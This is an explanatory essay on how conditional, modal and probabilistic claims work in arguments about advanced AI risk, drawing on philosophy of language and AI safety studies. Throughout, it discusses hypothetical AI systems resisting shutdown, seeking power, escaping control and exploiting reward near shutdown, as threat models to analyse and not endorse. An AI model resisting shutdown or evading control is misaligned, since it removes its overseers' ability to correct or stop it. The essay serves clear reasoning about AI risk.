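# Conditional and unconditional claims in arguments about advanced AI risk

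## How a conditional claim differs from a prediction

A conditional claim has the form "if A, then C". Someone who makes one commits to a link between A and C but leaves open whether A is true. An unconditional claim, or prediction, is a claim that something will happen, or will happen with a stated probability, with no "if" attached. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe are conditional. They describe what a system would do if it had certain goals and abilities, but governments and the public mostly want to know whether the catastrophe will happen.

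The difference is easiest to see in one sentence about AI, written three ways:

- "If a system has goal X, it will resist shutdown."
- "A system might resist shutdown."
- "AI systems will resist shutdown."

Someone who says "if a system has goal X, it will resist shutdown" claims only that the behaviour comes with the goal. To refute this, a critic needs a system that has goal X and lets its operators switch it off. Pointing out that nobody has built a system with goal X does not refute the claim, because the speaker never said that anybody had.

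A speaker who says a system "might" resist claims roughly that nothing they know rules resistance out. A thousand obedient systems would not refute that claim, but a reason why no system could resist would, such as a power switch that no software can reach.

"AI systems will resist shutdown" is a prediction, so systems that shut down on request are evidence against it. Before anyone can check it, it must specify which systems it covers, whether it means all or only some of them, and by what date. If developers built AI systems for a century and every one shut down on request, the prediction would be false. The conditional claim that a system with goal X would resist shutdown could still be true, because those systems may not have had goal X.

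### A few terms from AI

In this literature, a system's goal is the outcome that its behaviour is well described as aiming at. Saying that a system has a goal does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Reward is a score that developers use in reinforcement learning, a common kind of training that adjusts the system to do more of whatever scores well. A system's goal can differ from what earns reward, because the system may end up aiming at something that merely accompanied high scores during training.

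An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) restates the usual worry about shutdown in these terms. Staying switched on is useful for a wide range of reward functions (rules that assign scores), even if the agent doesn't care about survival for its own sake, because an agent that is off can achieve very little. The thesis that some instrumental goals serve many different final goals is called instrumental convergence.

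A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. Such a system is not necessarily dangerous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people might still keep an unaligned system under control with sufficient safety measures. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Neither definition implies that anyone will build such a system.

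### The second premise

Logicians call the "if" part of a conditional the antecedent and the "then" part the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example: someone warns you that you will get a shock if you touch a certain wire, and you leave the wire alone. Philosophers still disagree about what determines whether the warning was true. On one family of theories, it depends on facts such as whether the wire was live and whether you were insulated. On the rival theory, which logic textbooks teach, the warning was true because you didn't touch the wire, since every conditional with a false antecedent is true. Both camps agree that a conditional is false when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false.

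People also accept conditionals whose antecedents they think unlikely, and they are right to. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose partner is about to go away doubts there will be any reason to call, but says that if there is, they will need a phone number. Similarly, a researcher can believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be disastrous while doubting that anybody will build one.

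To get a prediction out of a conditional, a speaker needs another premise. The standard form of inference is modus ponens, which runs from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C":

1. If a system has goal X, it will resist shutdown.
2. Developers will build a system that has goal X.
3. So developers will build a system that will resist shutdown.

This argument is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. In the encyclopedia's example, every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. Without line 2, nothing follows about any system that anyone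 will build, however good the case for line 1. Establishing the antecedent means giving evidence for line 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that the philosopher drew the same distinction for science in general, separating "conditional scientific predictions" ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from "unconditional scientific prophecies" ("Y will take place"). He thought natural science deals mostly in the conditional kind. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they combine conditional laws with statements about where the sun, moon and earth are. Popper held that this works over long periods only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", and human society is not such a system.

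If Popper was right, unconditional long-range predictions about AI's effects on society are hard to defend, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. His argument has less force against a forecaster who offers a probability and expects to revise it. Some philosophers also deny that he showed that there are no knowable laws of social development.

A conditional doesn't always contain the word "if". Scientific laws usually take the form "All As are X", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a concealed conditional: if anything is an A, then it is X. Similarly, "Misaligned superintelligences resist shutdown" is naturally understood as a claim about any such machine that might exist, although it is worded like a report on existing machines.

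The strength of the evidence for line 2 depends heavily on what goal X is. Present systems plausibly qualify already if X is "finish the assigned task", but the matter is open if X is a lasting aim of escaping human control. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, allows that blackmail or sabotage by an AI model may already be malign even when it serves some other objective. But it treats the claim that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control an enduring goal as unproven.

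Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that an agent can have many final goals at once. Staying on may help a system with its task but still be worse by its goals overall if it also gives weight to what people want. For such a system, "if it has goal X, it will resist shutdown" may be false. A defender can repair the conditional by adding to the antecedent that the system cares little about human wishes, even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe. Each addition makes the conditional more secure but the antecedent harder to establish, because a system has to meet more conditions to satisfy it.

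### The same point in probabilities

Few people in this debate are certain of either premise, so it helps to have a version that allows for degrees of confidence. Let H be the harm in question, say an AI system that resists shutdown and does serious damage. Let A be the antecedent, that developers build a system with goal X. The conditional probability P(H|A) is the probability of H on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(A and H) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero. Since A is either true or false, the overall probability of harm has two parts:

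P(H) = P(A) × P(H|A) + P(not A) × P(H|not A)

Now some invented numbers, which are nobody's estimate. Suppose P(A) is 0.2, P(H|A) is 0.9 and P(H|not A) is 0.01. Then

P(H) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.18 + 0.008 = 0.188

Someone with these beliefs is 90% confident that harm follows if developers build the system, and gives harm itself a probability of just under 19%. There is no inconsistency in that. (Nor is 19% small, for a serious harm. Whether it is enough to justify doing something is a separate question.)

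If both conditional probabilities stay fixed and only P(A) changes, the probability of harm is 0.722 when P(A) is 0.8 and about 0.028 when P(A) is 0.02. So two people can agree about how a system with goal X would behave and still differ by a factor of about 26 over how likely the harm is. An argument about what goal X would lead to can't settle their dispute, because they already agree about that.

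A high P(H|A) doesn't show that A makes any difference to the risk. To find out whether it does, one has to compare it with the last term, P(H|not A), which gets less attention than it deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who knows that a match is off because all the players have flu. Asked whether it will go ahead, the speaker answers, "If it rains, the match will be cancelled". The speaker believes this but has still misled the listener, because the match is off whatever the weather. If A is rain and H is cancellation, P(H|A) and P(H|not A) are both close to 1.

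### Four errors

Four mistakes turn up again and again when people move between conditionals and predictions about AI.

One mistake is to drop the condition and assert the consequent as a prediction without establishing the antecedent. For example, a writer might argue that a system with goal X would resist shutdown, then conclude that AI will resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) avoid this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They explain how more resources or continued operation could become useful to a system with some other objective, but add that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Their illustrative route from an AI-related hazard to an existential outcome passes through large-scale spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. They require a separate argument for each step, since a good argument for one does not settle the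 others.

Changing "might" to "will" is a different mistake, and it can happen even when a claim has no "if". For example, researchers report that loss of control is plausible, and a headline says it will happen. The review by Uuk and colleagues could easily be misreported this way. They assessed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They say explicitly that "plausible" grades the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. They also warn against the opposite mistake of reading "weakly plausible" as "unlikely". The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the finding is of limited use for judging newer ones.

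The next error is assuming that a result from a simplified model, such as a set of equations or a staged test, also holds in the real world. For example, someone proves that most agents in a mathematical model avoid shutdown, and a reader concludes that most real AI systems will too.

Thorstad discusses such a case, a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Their agent has learned some reward function that gives the right behaviour in every state it visited in training. It then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never visited, including one it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its rewards for shutdown and for the revisitable state produces a function under which shutting down is no longer the best choice, provided the agent gives later rewards enough weight. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is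 equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has an equally likely counterpart that doesn't, and adding more revisitable states can make the chance that the agent favours shutdown arbitrarily small.

Thorstad objects to the theorem's assumption of equal likelihood, not to its mathematics. He argues that trained systems apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. In his example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too, even if its training included no albino snakes. He grants that systems do this imperfectly, and that it might be safer to give them more experience of shutdown requests in training. The theorem is a conditional claim that assumes equal likelihood, so anyone applying it to real systems has to defend that assumption for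 those systems. Thorstad also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't themselves argue that the new states in their model are common or that they involve catastrophe.

Experiments raise the same difficulty. Uuk and colleagues found that none of their 19 studies had high external validity, the degree to which a finding holds outside the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats recent tests of abilities such as self-replication and shutdown resistance as evidence about components, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that responsible researchers could never run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties.

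People who want to rule out harm typically make the mistake of denying the antecedent. They argue that if a system has goal X, there will be harm; no system will have goal X; so there will be no harm. This argument is invalid even if both premises are true. When P(A) is zero, the formula above reduces to P(H) = P(H|not A), the probability of harm if no system has goal X, and neither premise implies that this number is small.

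Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can also do severe damage by misusing systems that have little autonomy. Resistance to shutdown, too, has more than one possible source. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent whose human operators want it to shut down, but which mistakenly treats the usefulness of steps towards shutdown as reward. The agent may then have an incentive to stay on and keep collecting reward for approaching a shutdown that it never completes. An argument that no system will value survival as a means to some other end does not apply to this case.

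A critic who finds a real flaw in an argument for catastrophe may also make the mistake of inferring from it that no catastrophe will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Finding the flaw removes one reason to expect the harm, but the critic would need separate evidence to show that the harm is unlikely.

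## What "if", "might", "would" and "will" commit a speaker to

Judging whether a writer has wrongly turned a "might" into a "will" requires knowing how the two words differ. Philosophers and linguists have worked on this since the 1960s, mostly using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could go, and the actual world is one of them. The theories differ over which worlds a speaker's claim is about and how many of those worlds have to turn out as the speaker says.

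### Three meanings of "could"

Linguists call words such as "can", "could", "might" and "must" modals. Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, argued that the meaning of a modal depends on a body of facts or rules. Something must be so if it follows logically from that body, and can be so if it is compatible with it. A phrase beginning "in view of" makes the body explicit. In an example from lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the claim that John might have been the murderer, in view of the evidence, is true if he is the murderer in at least one possible world compatible with that evidence. The claim that he must go to jail, in view of the law, is true if he goes to jail in every possible world compatible with what the law provides.

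Speakers usually leave the "in view of" phrase out. "AI could end humanity" then has at least three readings:

- In view of what the speaker knows, nothing rules it out. This is epistemic possibility, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* contrasts with possibility under the laws of nature.
- In view of the laws of nature, nothing rules it out. This is physical possibility.
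- In view of the technology that people have now, somebody could bring it about. This is technical possibility.

Something can be physically possible without being epistemically possible, and vice versa. The laws of nature presumably allowed some AI system to end humanity last year, but everyone knows that none did, so it is not epistemically possible that one did. Conversely, someone who knows little physics can truthfully say that, for all they know, a machine could do something that physics in fact forbids. Physics may also allow many machines that nobody can build yet.

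Two people can therefore argue about "AI could end humanity" without disagreeing. If the speaker means that nothing we know rules out extinction by some later system, a critic who replies that present systems don't control any factories or weapons misses the point, because that reply addresses technical possibility. A writer makes the opposite mistake by starting from "we can't rule it out" and then describing extinction as something AI has the power to cause.

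Epistemic possibility also depends on whose knowledge is in question. The less people know, the fewer possibilities they can rule out, so a listener learns more from a "might" said by someone who has studied the matter for years than from one said by someone who hasn't, though neither speaker has given a probability.

### "Would" and "might"

Conditionals come in two grammatical kinds, and a famous pair of sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows that the difference matters. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false if Oswald acted alone. Philosophers call the sentence with "did" an indicative conditional and the one with "would have" a counterfactual. (The name is slightly misleading. A doctor can argue that if Jones had taken arsenic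 he would have exactly the symptoms he has, and conclude that he probably took it.)

Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) give the standard accounts of "if A, would C". Both start from the idea that some possible worlds are closer to the actual one than others. To work out what would happen if you dropped a glass, you imagine a world much like ours in which you drop it, rather than one in which magic has made the glass unbreakable.

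On Lewis's account, put simply, "if A, would C" is true when C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true, and many worlds may tie for closest. Stalnaker's account uses a selection function, a rule that takes a world and a supposition and returns a single world where the supposition is true. The conditional is true when C is true in the world selected for A.

Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts differ about a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Worlds where it lands heads seem as close as worlds where it lands tails, so on Lewis's account "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. On Stalnaker's account, either "it would have landed heads" or "it would not have landed heads" has to be true, although it may be indeterminate which.

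Lewis and Stalnaker also disagree about "might". Lewis defined "if A, might C" as the denial of "if A, would not C", so it is true if C is true in at least one of the closest A-worlds. Stalnaker can't accept this definition because he selects only one A-world. Denying that C would be false in that world amounts to saying that C would be true there, so "might" would mean the same as "would". He instead took "if A, might C" to mean that, for all the speaker knows, C would happen if A did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's equivalence as controversial.

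Suppose a researcher can defend only the claim "If a company built a superintelligence, it might escape control," and an optimist replies that it would stay under control. On Lewis's account, "might" contradicts "would not", so if the researcher's claim is true, the optimist's is false. On Stalnaker's account, the optimist's claim may still be true, because the researcher's claim means only that nothing the researcher knows rules out an escape, and the optimist may know more.

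Under either account, the researcher cannot go on to say that the superintelligence *would* escape. On Lewis's, "it might escape" and "it might not" can both be true, and each refutes the opposite "would". The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is as strong as a "would" claim, so on a Lewis-style reading it is false if anyone survives in even one of the closest worlds where someone builds superintelligence.

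Lewis's standard is arguably too demanding. Most people say there is a 50% chance that the unflipped coin would have landed heads. If "would" requires heads in every relevant world, that chance should be zero. So it seems unfair to hold everybody who says "would" to this standard, and it is often more useful to ask them how probable they think C is, given A.

### Adding to the "if"

If you strike a dry match, it will light. If you strike a dry match in a room without oxygen, it won't. Both statements are true, although the second keeps the first one's condition and adds another. So "if A, C" does not entail "if A and B, C". Logicians call this mistaken inference antecedent strengthening. Adding further conditions can reverse the outcome repeatedly. In a sequence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Lewis, an Olympic athlete would have won the race, one with a broken leg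 would have lost, and one with a broken leg racing against snails would have won.

Lewis and Stalnaker can explain this. The closest worlds where you strike the match contain oxygen, because ours does. Worlds without oxygen are more distant, and you consider them only when the extra clause is added.

Some philosophers reject this explanation and think that "if A, would C" requires C in every relevant A-world, not only in the closest ones, which makes antecedent strengthening valid. Their best evidence is that the order of the claims matters. Once someone has said that an athlete with a broken leg would have lost, it sounds wrong to add that an Olympic athlete would have won. On their view, mentioning the broken leg makes listeners take worlds with broken legs into account, so the set of relevant worlds changes partway through the apparent counterexamples. The dispute continues, but both camps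 agree that speakers rely on background facts that they don't state.

Disagreements about AI safeguards often have this structure. Consider two claims:

- "If a company runs a system with goal X, the system will stop its operators from shutting it down."
- "If a company runs a system with goal X and the operators have a power switch that no software can reach, it won't."

These claims are compatible, so a critic who establishes the claim about a system with the power switch has not refuted the simpler claim, which doesn't mention the switch. The person who made the simpler claim also can't extend it to a system with the switch. The well-known dispute over whether a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch is partly an example of this, because the critics describe a robot with further goals or constraints.

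What the two sides need to settle is whether a company that ran such a system would also have the safeguard, and how well it would work. Not every addition matters: a light switch still works if you paint it red. But when an addition does matter, the question becomes one of probability. Let B be the safeguard. Then

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm has a probability of 0.9 without the safeguard and 0.05 with it. If developers who build the system have a 95% chance of installing the safeguard, the probability of harm given that the system is built, P(C|A), is about 0.09. If they have a 50% chance, it is about 0.48. People who agree about what the safeguard does can therefore disagree by a factor of about five on how likely harm is if someone builds the system.

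Context often decides which background facts people keep fixed. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, someone discussing Caesar's brutality might say that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his choice of weapons might say he would have used catapults. Similarly, when people ask what a superintelligence would do to "our" defences, one person may be imagining today's defences and another the defences that will exist by the time anyone can build a superintelligence.

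Long chains of conditionals are vulnerable for the same reason. The usual counterexample concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist head of the FBI. If he had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that a Russian-born Hoover would have been a traitor, because the second conditional assumes that he was American.

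An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a superintelligence would arrive soon if governments took over AI development, and that it would have little government supervision if it arrived soon. It would be absurd to conclude that a government takeover would lead to little government supervision. Each step in such a chain has to include the earlier suppositions, because "if A, B" and "if A and B, C" together imply "if A, C".

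### Defaults and generics

"Agents seek power" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". "Birds fly" is true despite penguins, and people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although only a small share of mosquitoes do. Generics can be true at widely varying frequencies, so someone who accepts "agents seek power" has not said how many agents do.

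A default claim, such as "agents seek power by default", adds that the behaviour occurs unless something intervenes. It can naturally be understood as describing a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile, which roughly means that it would break if somebody dropped it. Wrapping the glass in foam may prevent the break, but it doesn't show that the glass was never fragile. Similarly, a system that doesn't seek power after developers trained it not to is not a clear counterexample to the default claim.

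Because default claims tolerate exceptions, a speaker who never says what counts as an intervention can explain away every counterexample. "Agents seek power unless something stops them" then comes close to "agents seek power unless they don't". The philosopher Nelson Goodman met a related difficulty in 1947 when he tried to specify the conditions under which a struck match lights. He needed to say which background facts we may assume. The obvious answer is the facts that would still hold if somebody struck the match, but that is another counterfactual. Someone who makes a default claim about AI can avoid the problem by listing the interventions in advance. If the list includes only training aimed specifically at preventing power-seeking, a system that had no such training and did not seek power would be evidence against the claim.

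A claim about what happens by default can be true even if that outcome never occurs. Houseplants die by default, since they die unless somebody waters them, but in a house with a careful owner they may all survive. Even if AI systems would seek power by default, predicting that they will requires evidence that developers won't intervene or that their interventions won't work. If a critic points to a thousand well-behaved systems whose developers worked hard on their behaviour, those systems are good evidence that the interventions succeeded, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without them.

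The default can still reasonably affect what people expect of the next case. If you were told that Tweety is a bird, you would expect it to fly until you learned that it is a penguin. Similarly, someone who accepts "agents seek power by default" may expect a new system to seek power if they know nothing else about it. But they know a good deal about most real systems, including that developers trained them, and they have to take that into account.

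### "Will"

Most linguists treat "will" as a modal too. Many of their theories treat it rather like "must", so that "it will rain" is true if it rains in all the best candidates for the future, such as the most likely or most normal ones. In *Will done Better*, Cariani and Santorio (2018) argue that such theories can't be right because they rule out sensible uncertainty about the future.

In their example, Cynthia decides each day by a random draw whether to wear a Warriors cap, a Giants cap or no cap, each with a one in three chance. Your confidence that she will wear a Warriors cap tomorrow should therefore be one third. But if "she will wear a Warriors cap" meant that she wears one in all the open futures, your confidence should be zero, because you know that she wears a Giants cap in some of them.

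Their own proposal uses Stalnaker's selection function. "Will" selects one of the possible continuations of history up to now, the future that actually comes about. "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap" is true if she wears one in that future. Believing it to degree one third means giving one third of your confidence to futures in which she wears one.

The proposal also explains why "it will not rain" means the same as "it is not the case that it will rain". "Must" behaves differently, since "Sam must not pass" does not mean the same as "it is not the case that Sam must pass". On the proposal, "will" concerns a single future, so denying that it rains in that future is the same as saying that it doesn't rain in it.

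A person can give "AI will end humanity" a probability of 1%, 10% or 90% without any confusion about the word "will". They don't have to think that every open future ends that way, or that nobody could prevent it. Cariani and Santorio mention an old observation that a bet on rain tomorrow differs from a bet that rain tomorrow is inevitable, because you can win the first and lose the second. Similarly, if AI ended humanity through avoidable accidents, the prediction "AI will end humanity" would still have been true.

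Some philosophers doubt that there is yet any fact about which future is the actual one. Cariani and Santorio reply that their account works either way. If there is no such fact, they say, it is indeterminate which future "will" selects. The philosopher John MacFarlane finds this intriguing but wonders what "indeterminate" means here, since everyone already agrees that several futures are possible.

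A speaker can have any degree of confidence in a "will" claim, but flatly asserting one usually signals high confidence. Before a coin toss, you should be 50% confident that the coin will land tails, but it would be odd to assert "The coin will land tails". In *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, Cariani and Santorio contrast this with "The 2022 World Cup will take place in Qatar", which people could properly assert in advance even though a chain of flukes might have moved the tournament. They call explaining this difference an open problem, and tentatively suggest that a "will" claim may resemble a bet on which future is actual.

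The contrast with "probably" has a simpler explanation in how conversation works. A speaker who is 60% confident can say "AI will probably take most office jobs", so if they leave out "probably", listeners reasonably assume they had grounds for doing so. If AI never takes most office jobs, the flat prediction was false, but the person who said "probably" may still have judged the evidence correctly. Dropping "probably" from a quotation therefore misrepresents the speaker, even if the event happens.

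A "will" can also inherit a condition from an earlier sentence. Cariani and Santorio take an example from the linguist Peter Klecha: "The supplies might arrive tomorrow. It will be late in the day." The second sentence means only that if the supplies arrive tomorrow, they will arrive late in the day. Suppose an essay says, "A company might build a superintelligence this decade. It will resist every attempt to switch it off." In context, the second sentence is conditional on a company building a superintelligence. Quoted alone, it sounds like an unconditional prediction, so a journalist can drop the condition without changing a word.

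### How likely is an "if"?

In a passage published in 1931, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that two people arguing over "if p, then q?" are adding p hypothetically to what they know and arguing about q on that basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* describes the passage as very influential. Ernest Adams made the idea precise in the 1960s and 1970s. He proposed that an indicative conditional "if A, then C" is acceptable to the degree P(C|A), the probability of C given A.

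Suppose A is "a company builds a superintelligence this decade", C is "there is a catastrophe this decade", and someone puts P(A) at 0.1 and P(C|A) at 0.2. By Adams's thesis, they should give "if a company builds one, there will be a catastrophe" a credibility of 0.2, and most people would surely say the same.

Logic textbooks give a different answer. They treat "if A, then C" as equivalent to "not A, or C", which logicians call the material conditional. With the same numbers,

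P(not A or C) = P(not A) + P(A) × P(C|A) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a company will build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance of a catastrophe if one does. They should be 92% confident in the material conditional "if a company builds a superintelligence, there will be a catastrophe", mainly because they think it 90% likely that nobody will build one. They should be even more confident, at 98%, in the material conditional "if a company builds one, there will be no catastrophe", because the probability that a company builds one and a catastrophe follows is only 2%. Anyone who asks experts "how likely is it that if A, then C?" should therefore make clear that they want P(C|A), the probability of C given A.

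Defenders of the textbook reading reply to this problem, as Jackson (1979) reports, that such a conditional may be true but improper to assert. They argue that someone who is nearly certain that A is false should say so, because "A is false" is the stronger and more informative claim. This may defend the logic, but it doesn't make 0.92 a sensible measure of how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

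It is tempting to look for some better proposition than "not A, or C", one whose probability always equals P(C|A). In 1976 Lewis proved that there can't be one, given modest assumptions. In outline:

1. Suppose there is such a proposition. Call it "A→C". Its probability has to equal P(C|A) for every reasonable state of belief, including those people reach by learning something new.
2. Someone who learns that C is true will then give C a probability of 1 on the supposition that A, so they give A→C a probability of 1. Someone who learns that C is false will give A→C a probability of 0.
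3. Before learning either, the probability of A→C has to be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely C is. That is 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C), which is just P(C).
4. But by the supposition it is also P(C|A). So P(C|A) = P(C).

So C could never become more or less likely when we suppose A, for any A compatible with both C and its denial. This is absurd, because supposing that Cynthia wears some cap raises the probability that she wears a Warriors cap from one third to one half.

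The same case has three possibilities, each with probability 1/3. Every proposition is a set of these possibilities, so its probability must be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. No proposition has probability 1/2, yet that is how confident you should be that if Cynthia wears a cap, it will be a Warriors cap.

Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from this. Edgington (1986) concludes that asserting C on the supposition of A is not equivalent to asserting any proposition. Cariani and Santorio sketch a way to keep treating conditionals as propositions by making those propositions more fine-grained. They suggest that you may not know which cap Cynthia would have chosen on a day when she wears none, in addition to not knowing which world is actual. Each of the three worlds then splits into two cases, and the conditional is true in three of the resulting six, which restores the value of one half. Sikorski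 (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, questions Adams's thesis itself and argues that experiments on how people judge conditionals give it no good support.

In arguments about AI, Adams's thesis still works well as advice on what to ask for, namely the probability of the outcome given the condition. When a speaker says "I'm 90% sure that if someone builds it, we lose control", 90% is the chance of losing control if it is built, not the overall chance of losing control.

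### What is inevitable, and given what

"If a company builds a superintelligence, disaster must follow" can mean two things. Here A stands for "a company builds a superintelligence" and C for "disaster follows". The first reading is that C is true in every relevant possible world where A is true, written □(A ⊃ C), where □ means "necessarily" and ⊃ is the material conditional. The second is that once A is true, C can no longer be avoided, written A ⊃ □C. The readings differ in the scope of "necessarily", meaning how much of the sentence it applies to.

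The first doesn't entail the second. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. It doesn't follow that if Tom is a bachelor, he was bound to be unmarried, because he could have married last spring. The necessity applies only to the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried. To conclude that he was bound to be unmarried, you would also need to show that he was bound to be a bachelor.

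It is hard to deny that, necessarily, if a superintelligence sets out to kill everyone, has the means to do it, and nobody stops it, then everyone dies. But this is only because the "if" clause includes so much. Even if all those conditions were met, somebody could perhaps have stopped the machine, so the deaths may not have been inevitable.

The claim that disaster is inevitable once a company builds the machine is much stronger. It implies that nothing anyone does afterwards would help, whether they change the machine's goals, cut its power or build a second machine to watch it. It therefore needs evidence that each of these would fail, and an argument that has "nobody stops it" among its premises doesn't provide any.

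## Nordmann's "if and then" objection, and when a possibility justifies action

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described a common way of dropping the condition well before the present debate about AI. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised arguments about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and human enhancement (the hoped-for use of technology to remove human limits such as ageing). The sentences he criticised begin with something people might one day invent and end with a consequence they supposedly have to deal with now. The speaker presents the invention as merely possible in the first half of the sentence but treats it as inevitable by the second. Nordmann called this "foreshortening the conditional" and found it among both people who look forward to such inventions and people who fear them.

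One of Nordmann's examples is the argument that if machine intelligence leads to machines that act more and more on their own, we need to change the criminal law to hold machines responsible. The condition concerns an uncertain future, but "need" is in the present tense. The conditional implies only that we would need to change the law if such machines arrived. To conclude that we should start now, a speaker has to add that the machines are coming, or at least that they are likely enough, and the law slow enough to change, to justify starting early.

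### Life extension and the Netherlands

Nordmann accepts that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality from people amounts to murder. He objects to a shortened version of this conditional, in which anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder.

The shortened version drops the condition that we can conquer ageing and puts doubt about the research in its place. It also turns the question whether withholding immortality is murder into the claim that it is. It treats doubting that a treatment is possible as withholding it, although nobody can withhold a treatment that doesn't exist. Nordmann doesn't attribute this version to anybody, so it may be a caricature. The nearest he comes is quoting Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension, who sees no difference between preventing a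 death with medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing.

People on either side of the AI debate can make the same mistake. "If a superintelligence could cure every disease, delaying it would cost lives" is a reasonable conditional, but it doesn't follow that people who want to slow AI research are killing patients. Someone may also be right that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but that alone doesn't make engineers at AI companies accomplices to mass murder.

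Nordmann contrasts the immortality argument with the conditional that if present warming trends continue, the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades. People responded to this by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, not by working out an ethics for life under water. Foreshortening partly means skipping such questions, which are about the past and present. Nordmann thinks that present conditions alone determine whether the antecedent is or can be satisfied.

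The contrast is useful, but it doesn't show that people should ignore a conditional until somebody has established its antecedent. The question about the trends is worth asking because losing the Netherlands would be so bad. And people who try to stop the warming are acting on the conditional, hoping to make its antecedent false.

Many warnings about AI have this purpose too. Someone who says "if a company builds a superintelligence, everyone will die" usually wants to stop companies from building one. Whether the warning resembles the Dutch case or the immortality case depends on what the speaker does next. A speaker who then examines what developers can build now and how quickly their methods are improving is asking the questions Nordmann wants people to ask.

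### Is the reasoning credulous?

One of Nordmann's three objections to foreshortened arguments is that they rest on credulity and shouldn't be mistaken for tough-minded foresight. He quotes a 2006 newspaper article predicting routine memory enhancement and brain implants within 30 years. The journalist argued that this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios under discussion, but the most conservative scenario can still be very unlikely. Nordmann complains that the assessment drew on no cognitive scientists or medical researchers. Repeating a scenario may also make it more convincing than the evidence warrants, since experiments suggest that imagining an event can raise people's belief that it will happen.

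Trend lines can also hide a condition. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress".

That phrase determines very little. If the speed rises by the same amount every four years, it reaches about 170 bits a minute, or about 20 letters, in 2020. If it multiplies by 20 every four years, it reaches about 1.4 million bits a minute. Both are far from the speed of natural speech. Nordmann's own, more basic objection is that no existing trend leads from operating a device by concentrating hard to communicating thoughts, so there is nothing to extrapolate.

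These are good criticisms of particular arguments, but they don't discredit forecasting from trends in general. Nordmann himself accepts the forecast of global warming, because people checked that the trend was real and its continuation required no breakthroughs.

His criticism of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks from AI, is less convincing. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so it is important to consider that people may build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we can't be certain" to "both outcomes are equally likely". He compares it to creationists who say that if biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, they should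 accept creationism as just another unproven theory.

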